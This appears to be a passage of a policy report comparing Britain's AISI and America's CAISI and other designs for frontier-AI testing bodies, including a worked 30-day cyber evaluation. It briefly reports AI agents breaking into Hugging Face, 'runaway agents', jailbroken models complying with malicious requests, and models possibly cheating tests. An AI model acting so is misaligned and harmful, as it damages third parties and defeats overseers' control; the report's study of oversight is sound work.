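Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister, Narayan, rather than to the institute. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July. She did not ask about AISI's own runaway agents, which the institute had disclosed the month before. She also questioned whether Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research agency ARIA, could keep that post while working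 for Anthropic.

Parliament does get some answers. De Zoete told a committee in September that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, and on 30 November the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees, questioned Burnham about AI. MPs can embarrass ministers in public at these hearings, but they can't judge an evaluation that relies on secret information unless they have their own experts with security clearance.

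### The American institute inside NIST

President Biden's administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long experience of measurement and does not regulate companies. This suited an institute that needed developers to volunteer their models. It also placed the institute's director below the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, whereas Hogarth had no such chain of command above him.

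The institute was vulnerable when President Trump took office in January 2025 because virtually all of its staff were on probation, which made them much easier to dismiss than other civil servants. The policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that on the administration's first day, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. The office later made clear that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived. Any new agency that hires quickly runs this risk, because nearly all of its staff are on probation at the same time.

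Ball thought the institute was in danger partly because of a misunderstanding. The Biden administration had used "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to catastrophe, so many people in Washington believed the institute wanted to censor AI. Ball knew of nothing it had published that supported this belief. He argued for keeping the institute and raising its budget, because he thought testing for catastrophic risks was plainly a job for government and rebuilding the team elsewhere would waste effort.

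In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute CAISI and put more emphasis on standards, national security and foreign AI, but kept the staff's main task the same. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that September reflected the new emphasis. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The finding was useful to businesses choosing a model, and it also suited the administration, which wanted them to buy American.

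By May 2026, CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations with an annual allocation of about $10 million. AISI's £66 million (about $89 million) is nearly nine times as much.

### CAISI loses its leaders

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had no tie to Anthropic and, unlike Burns, had government experience, as an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. MeriTalk reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

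The vacancy came at a bad time, when officials were carrying out the June executive order on testing and had told CAISI to stop publishing. An acting director who also runs a large agency has less time to argue for the centre, and if he makes developers a promise, they can't be sure his successor will keep it.

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its second new name in 16 months. The latest renaming gave it no new powers.

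A reported change in who CAISI answers to may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article describes fears that officials could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, but gives no example of this happening.

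Congress has been asking questions since the summer but has not settled the centre's future. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST by law, and OpenAI has asked for more funding and support for it. A law would stop an administration from abolishing CAISI on its own. It would not fill the director's post or protect the centre's right to publish unless Congress wrote those requirements into it. JASON's experience shows that a unit with supporters in Congress may still struggle to secure funding.

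### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He is not an AI researcher, and the Force is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express's *Who is Jay Clayton?* The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

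*Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) lists the force's three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are also members. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

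The Force's report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The subjects include threats to banks, power, transport, farming and water. The report is due within 120 days, which means the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

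The Force's charter also leaves open whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. On 9 October the Force said that developers must report such incidents, but since the legal question is unsettled, it isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused. Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force can replace enforceable rules. One of them, Lori Trahan, said that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority.

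The Force could either help CAISI or leave it with less to do. The Force's report needs evidence about what models can do, and CAISI has tested more of them than any other civilian agency in the United States. Kupor could help CAISI hire, because his office controls much of federal recruitment. But none of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, and Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. When the Force considers standards for advanced models, a senior advocate for the intelligence agencies will be in the chair, and CAISI will have no advocate of equal rank.

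### How the two institutes compare

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $89 million) | About $10 million |
| Testing record | More than 30 models by April 2026 | At least 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Heads during 2026 | Beaumont (interim), then de Zoete, later with Burnikell | Burns, Fall, then Raman (acting) |
| Contact with the head of government | Open and formal | Informal, according to unnamed former officials |
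| Publication in late 2026 | Continuing | Stopped |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

Britain's Taskforce had been working for four months when the American institute had only been announced. The Americans then caught up in some respects, and CAISI's total of 40 evaluations is impressive for its budget. That total isn't directly comparable with AISI's, because one model can undergo several evaluations and AISI also pays for research and grants. Still, the totals show that a small institute can test many models if developers cooperate and other agencies lend their experts.

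Funding affects which kinds of tests an institute can run. AISI built cyber ranges and kept measuring the same abilities for years. CAISI can borrow weapons scientists from the national laboratories, but it has less money for expensive projects that take months to produce results.

AISI also has an advantage in hiring because it can pay technical allowances and recruit foreigners, while CAISI's posts are open only to American citizens. The top salaries are similar, so CAISI's hiring difficulties probably come more from uncertainty than from pay. An engineer with several offers has reason to hesitate before joining a centre that lost two directors in four months and can't promise that anyone outside government will read the results.

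The two institutes differ less in independence than they appear to, because both answer to politicians, who can replace their leaders. Britain's AISI publishes unflattering results about American and Chinese models, but these rarely embarrass the British government. Outsiders don't know what it would do if a finding threatened a large investment that ministers wanted.

AISI has been more stable than CAISI so far. It has kept its budget and main task under three prime ministers from two parties. CAISI has also survived a change of governing party, which many of its supporters doubted in early 2025, but it has done less public work and its leadership has been less secure.

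### Design or politics

The two institutes' legal positions are too similar to explain why one did better. Both depend on voluntary access, and no law protects either institute's director or its right to publish. A British prime minister who disliked AISI could do most of what the White House did to CAISI, just as quickly.

The difference in budgets is easier to trace to the design of government. A British government with a majority in Parliament can plan spending several years ahead and expect to get it approved, while an American agency depends on annual decisions by a Congress that the president may not control. The British institute also benefited from an outside chair who knew the field and could ask the prime minister directly for money. CAISI's first leaders had to ask through NIST and the Commerce Department.

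Politics is the more likely explanation for what happened to CAISI's leaders and publications. Both governments dropped "Safety" from their institute's name in 2025, within four months of each other, and both wanted the institutes to pay more attention to security. AISI kept publishing after the change. CAISI did too for almost a year, so neither the new name nor its place in NIST forced it to stop. CAISI stopped publishing after officials intervened, while the NSA and others were taking a larger role in testing. The White House removed Burns during its quarrel with his former employer.

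The two countries also want different things from an institute. Most leading developers are American, so the US government deals with its own largest companies. It buys from some of them and has fought one in court. Britain has much less control over the companies, and a respected testing institute is one of its few ways to influence them. Burnham promoted AISI at the United Nations in September for this reason. British ministers of either party would lose some of this influence if they weakened the institute.

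These explanations can't be fully separated with only two countries to compare. The United States might have funded its institute better if Congress had set it up by law in 2023, or the same political quarrels might have affected it anyway.

### The value and the danger of closeness

Britain offers the best argument for putting a testing institute close to the head of government. In August 2025 Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser and began dividing her time between Downing Street and AISI, reporting directly to him and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). A finding could therefore reach the prime minister without passing through layers of officials who might not understand it. American uranium research lost time in 1941 because Lyman Briggs kept the British findings in his safe instead of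 passing them on.

A letter from AISI in November 2026 shows how quickly such advice can have an effect. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee on 30 November and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

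The letter was probably not the only cause, since Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and a cyber attack had just disrupted the work and pensions ministry. Still, a unit deep inside a department would have difficulty getting the same hearing. Some people make the same argument about CAISI, telling the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

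Closeness to government can also distort the institute's work. Leung's task as adviser included helping Britain to benefit from AI, and the government wanted investment from the same companies that AISI was testing. Burnham now wants AISI's evidence and draft standards for his G20 campaign. This gives the institute an audience but also puts pressure on it to produce findings that support the campaign. AISI's results would be less useful abroad if other governments saw it as Burnham's advocate.

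American critics fear more direct interference. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to shape the policy. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that Trump, through his appointments, is treating model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An informal reporting line makes these worries harder to resolve, because Congress can't easily check who asked for a change or whether the centre agreed.

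The British record suggests that closeness is worth having when outsiders can see it and the institute keeps publishing. Leung's role was public from the day she took it, and anyone can compare Burnham's speech with AISI's letter. But Burnham himself asked for the letter to be published, and he had good reason to want people to read it. A rule requiring AISI to publish its advice within a fixed time, except for properly classified material, would protect the publication of the next letter even if a prime minister disliked its contents.

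## Other places to put the work, and how the designs compare

AISI and CAISI are units inside government departments, so politicians can rename them, replace their directors or stop their reports. A government can instead pay another organisation to employ the testers. This could be a university, a research centre that works mainly for the state, or a company or nonprofit that specialises in evaluation.

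### FFRDCs and national laboratories

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) does research for a US government agency under a long contract, but its staff work for the university, nonprofit or company that runs it. Los Alamos began on similar terms in 1943, when its physicists worked for the University of California on an Army-guarded site. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of these centers in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Department of Energy sponsors 16, including most of the national laboratories, and the Pentagon sponsors ten. The centers together spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

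Many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to an FFRDC's staff, because their employer is a contractor. An FFRDC could therefore pay an AI researcher more than CAISI can, if its sponsor provided the money. Researchers who see classified information still need a clearance, so a center that did only classified work couldn't hire most foreign graduates.

An FFRDC can see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor can't. In return, the federal purchasing rule *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires it to act in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and bars it from using its privileged access to compete with private firms. That should reassure a developer lending an unreleased model, although Gallo notes that the ban on competing for federal research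 contracts doesn't cover the center's parent organisation, so the developer would need a separate promise from the parent.

The contracts run for up to five years, and the agency can renew them after a review. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Critics in Congress complain that agencies renew contracts without competition, oversee the centers poorly and let them drift into work outside their original purpose. The Department of Energy responded to such criticism by overseeing its laboratories more closely, and then faced complaints that it was micromanaging them.

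The Pentagon also sponsors 15 university-affiliated research centers. These have a similar long-term relationship with the government, but their mission must include education, and they can compete more freely for other contracts. A professor could probably combine secret AI testing with teaching more easily at one of these than at a remote weapons laboratory.

### What the laboratories already do with AI

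The national laboratories have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and some have already tested frontier models. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration began trying to extract dangerous nuclear information from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The laboratories later helped build a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear conversations, as FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported.

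National laboratories also have places to run cyber tests. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and its researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on it, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. A tester who could borrow that simulation would save the months it takes to build one.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has built a testbed called Mjölnir for the energy industry. Utilities and their suppliers upload a model, attack it and measure how easily it leaks information or lets an attacker take control, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Mjölnir measures how vulnerable a model is, not whether the model could break into a power company.

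### The plan to make FFRDCs the assessors

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that FFRDCs run the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The agencies named in the order would still write the tests. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign the job to an FFRDC, and the developer would give the center access directly. The center would test the model on an isolated network and keep complete logs. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still decide whether the model was a "covered frontier model".

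The government already divides the work this way when it buys cloud computing. Independent assessors check a cloud service's security, and federal officials then decide whether to accept the risk.

Liu suggests four centers that already do secret cyber work, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes her cost estimates, which she describes as a starting point. The first year would cost $30–75 million and later years $20–50 million. The centers would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually to complete 15 to 30 evaluations at first. Congress limits the Pentagon's federally funded research and development centers to 6,053 staff-years, so the scheme would use less than 1 per cent of the limit.

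On these figures, each evaluation would cost roughly $1.3–1.7 million once the system was running. CAISI has completed about 24 evaluations a year on a budget of $10 million, or about $420,000 each. The comparison is rough, because a classified network is expensive and CAISI borrows experts whom other agencies pay. But that rate falls within Liu's range of 15 to 30, which weakens her argument that CAISI may lack the staff to produce enough evaluations in time. She also passes over CAISI because it isn't a national security body, and the order keeps authority with agencies that are.

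The plan would make the assessors more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. All four centers work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the IDA center. The Pentagon must approve its FFRDCs' work before they start. A center that found the NSA's threshold badly designed would have to say so to an important customer, and JASON lost its DARPA contract over a smaller disagreement. The center's report would also be classified, so the public would learn no more than it does now.

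### A bigger CAISI or a new laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has also published two plans for strengthening the Commerce Department. One, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (2025), would turn CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to send urgent warnings directly to the National Security Council.

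CAISI+ would have its own computers for tests that need a model's weights. It might need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with 200,000 in one of xAI's training clusters, but they would have to withstand attacks by a hostile state. Under the plan, it would reach full capacity by early 2027, but CAISI hasn't received the money and has no realistic chance of meeting that date.

The other plan is for a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, which would work for Commerce alongside CAISI. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation of American Scientists compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish, which might attract people who would join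 neither CAISI nor a secret laboratory.

Before opening the laboratory, Commerce would have to show that no existing organisation could do the work as well and that the government had enough expertise to judge the results. It would also have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, clear the plan with the White House's procurement office, choose an operator and sign an agreement. NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months from first notice to contract. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about twelvefold in that time.

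The Federation's plans differ on what the existing centers can do. The case for a new laboratory is partly that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence and doesn't carry out the broad evaluations Commerce needs. Liu names the same institute as a possible assessor but wants only cyber tests, so both could be right. However, the institute's general experience with AI doesn't show that it can get the best performance out of a frontier model.

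### Institutes hosted by universities and research bodies

In 2024 Singapore's government chose an existing centre as its AI safety institute, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money. The researchers work for the university. The institute took part in the August 2026 secure-enclave trial of Google's model.

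South Korea placed its AI safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, in November 2024. The government had announced the plan six months earlier at an AI summit in Seoul. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor at Seoul Women's University. The government planned to employ about 30 people. Since January 2026 the country's AI law has given the institute a legal basis, which neither AISI nor CAISI has.

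Canada set up a small office in its industry ministry with C$50 million over five years, and divided the research between two other organisations. CIFAR, a research charity, gives grants to academics who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory, works on questions the government chooses. In January 2025, India announced a network in which a central hub gives projects to universities and other research institutes.

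These arrangements let academics keep their jobs and make it easier to involve doctoral students. The published work is mostly open research and shared tests, such as a 2025 exercise in which several countries tested AI agents in different languages. Little public evidence exists about how a campus institute would handle classified information. It would probably need a separate secure site and staff who could get clearance.

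A small country's institute may also find it harder to get access to unreleased models, because developers have less reason to satisfy it than one in Washington, where their largest government customers are. A host university gives researchers some distance from ministers, but the Alan Turing Institute changed direction after the technology secretary raised the question of its funding.

### Companies and nonprofits that test for governments

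A government can hire outside evaluation organizations that already have staff, software and contacts with developers. In 2023, while Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce was still recruiting its own team, it worked with the security company Trail of Bits and with ARC Evals, which later became METR. These organizations' employees don't become civil servants, and each contract sets out what they must keep secret.

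Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with CAISI to make a chemistry test called DualChem. They signed a joint research agreement (a CRADA) in February 2025 and released the test in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Experts prepared 600 questions whose answers could help either legitimate chemistry or a weapons project, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions. Scale keeps them private.

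Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem is useful for comparing models, but it can't replace a laboratory experiment with volunteers. Scale also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests. Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale in 2025. CAISI could reduce doubts about Scale's independence by holding the questions itself and rerunning the test on a few models.

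### Who chooses the auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can avoid one with a reputation for harsh reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating developers and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal draws on how an independent board oversees the accountants who audit public companies.

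Neutral assignment would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient auditor with more work. The scheme is optional, so developers could still stay out of it. An assigned auditor would still depend on the developer for access to the model, unless a law or binding contract guaranteed it.

State laws have so far done more to make developers disclose their use of outside evaluators than to regulate the evaluators. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. It doesn't require them to hire any outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists expects SB 53, New York's RAISE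 Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 to help make evaluation a central part of AI regulation. If that happens, demand for auditors could grow faster than the supply of qualified people.

### The designs side by side

The table gives the best available evidence for each design. It leaves out part-time panels such as JASON, which can review a test but can't run one every month.

| | Unit inside a ministry or agency | FFRDC or national laboratory | University or research-body host | Outside company or nonprofit |
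|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | About six months from funding to permanent institute in Britain | 17 months for NIST's cybersecurity center; no published time for assigning AI tests to an existing center | Six months in South Korea; Singapore used an existing centre | Britain used outside firms while still recruiting; DualChem took 20 months |
| Ability to hire | AISI has more than 100 technical staff; CAISI accepts only citizens | Free of many federal pay and hiring limits, but clearance excludes many people | Can draw on academics and students; no good figures on recruitment | Can set its own pay; no good figures on recruitment |
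| Handling of secrets | CAISI's agreements allow classified tests | Cleared staff and secure sites; top-secret tests of Claude in 2024 | No clear public example of a classified frontier test | METR handles company secrets; little public evidence on classified tests |
| Access to models | Often before release, but AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | Through CAISI's taskforce or individual projects | Singapore tested a released Google model | METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails |
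| Independence from companies | OpenAI helps fund AISI's grants | Federal rule bans organisational conflicts of interest | Many computer scientists have received company money | METR takes no payment for risk assessments; Anthropic pays Faculty |
| Independence from ministers | White House removed a CAISI director | Sponsor controls the money and the work | Turing Institute changed direction under pressure | Separate employer, but no good test where government is the main customer |
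| Freedom to publish | AISI publishes; CAISI stopped | Depends on sponsor; Liu's plan calls for classified reports | Normal for open research; no evidence on secret tests | OpenAI had to approve METR's report; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Durability | AISI and CAISI have both lasted about three years | Pacific Northwest contract dates from 1964 | None of the four institutes predates 2024 in this role | No long record of frontier testing for governments |

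AISI and CAISI show that a government could choose a design from the table and get a very different result from the country the evidence comes from. The national laboratories have lasted a long time, which is encouraging but indirect evidence, because they have spent most of that time on physics, energy and weapons. Their staff would still have to learn to test models that change every few months.

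No design in the table gives researchers a legal right to access an unreleased model, so even an independent laboratory with excellent staff could spend its first month waiting for a developer's lawyers to approve its request.

### Testing one model in 30 days

Suppose a government has 20 suitable researchers, four of them with security clearances, and $1 million to spend beyond their salaries. It must find out within 30 days whether an unreleased model could carry out a serious cyber attack. There are about 21 working days in that period, so the team has about 420 researcher-days.

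At the $168 AISI paid for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 40 attempts would cost only about $6,700 in computing. If the model succeeded in 12 of them, the exact 95 per cent interval for its true success rate would run from about 17 to 47 per cent, about half as wide as the interval for three successes in ten. If each attempt took two days to read and check, all 40 would take 80 of the 420 researcher-days.

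The test is hard to run because it needs a network like Zero Energy, which takes months to build. The team must already own a suitable network or borrow one.

An established in-house unit with a network and an access agreement could run the 40 attempts, test the model's safeguards and write a report with time to spare. AISI's quick report on Claude Mythos Preview suggests that this is realistic. But an American agency that still had to hire the 20 researchers would probably miss the deadline before any of them started, because ordinary hiring takes about 100 days.

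An existing federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) with cleared testers could use classified information about real attackers. Running one evaluation takes 12 to 16 person-months by Liu's figures, so 20 people could do it in a month. Her average cost is $1.3–1.7 million per evaluation, so the government would have to accept a smaller test or find more money. The 16 uncleared researchers could help only with open work, because their clearances would not arrive in time. A new FFRDC would not produce any results within 30 days.

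A university-hosted institute could start on public tests at once if the developer agreed to give it access to the unreleased model. Otherwise, it could only prepare the tests and wait for the public release. With its researchers working half-time, it would have 210 researcher-days, enough to run a test such as ExploitBench with AISI's free Inspect software and compare the score with those of earlier models. It could not say much about attacks on a whole network unless somebody lent it a network to test on.

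An outside evaluator with its own network and access to the model could run the full set of attempts, while the government's researchers chose the questions and checked the records. A letter of intent might let the evaluator start in the first week, as wartime contractors did, whereas an open competition for the contract could easily take the whole month. The $1 million would probably cover a short test on an existing network, but this is uncertain because evaluators rarely publish prices.

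For a government with no testing unit, the outside evaluator is probably the best choice. The government should still assign some of its own 20 researchers to read the model's failed and successful attempts. Otherwise it would pay for a score without knowing whether the model had cheated or the network had a fault.

### An open institute with a small cleared group

The same government could put its 16 uncleared researchers in an open civilian institute and keep the four with clearances in a separate group. In the first few days, the cleared group would look at intelligence on real attackers and write an unclassified instruction, such as to test whether the model can move from an office network to the computers that control a water plant. The institute would run the test. The cleared group would then compare the result with what it knew about attackers and tell ministers whether the danger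 was urgent.

This division would avoid the wait for clearance and let most of the researchers publish. It would also preserve some independent knowledge if officials silenced one of the bodies. The civilian team could keep its questions private without classifying them. In July 2026, NIST opened a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data, although its first tasks test image analysis rather than dangerous abilities.

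One objection to having two bodies is that they might build similar networks, buy similar computers and ask developers for the same model twice. A government with little money should buy only one highly secure computing facility and use borrowed or rented networks for open tests. It could also negotiate one access agreement that covers both teams. Some repetition is still worth paying for, because a second team might notice a fault that the first missed.

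Rivalry between the two bodies is harder to prevent. The body that handles secrets can claim that the civilian institute doesn't know the full story, and ministers can't easily tell whether that is true. Unnamed sources suggested that a contest for control contributed to CAISI's silence. A law could give each body its own subjects and guarantee the civilian institute's right to publish, but it would not stop the body that handles secrets from withholding information the institute needed.

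Exchange between the two can also be slow. Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier 16 months after the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude. The project involved much more than exchanging information, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole delay. But Anthropic wrote in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, rather than the technology, was the hardest part.

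Using Liu's three possible results for each standard, the cleared group could tell the institute on the same day that a model had exceeded a threshold, without revealing the test. That result might still need to stay private until the developer had improved its safeguards. The institute would also need more detail than the result to correct a faulty test. At least one member of the cleared group should therefore work with the open team every day, with authority to decide what the team needs to know.
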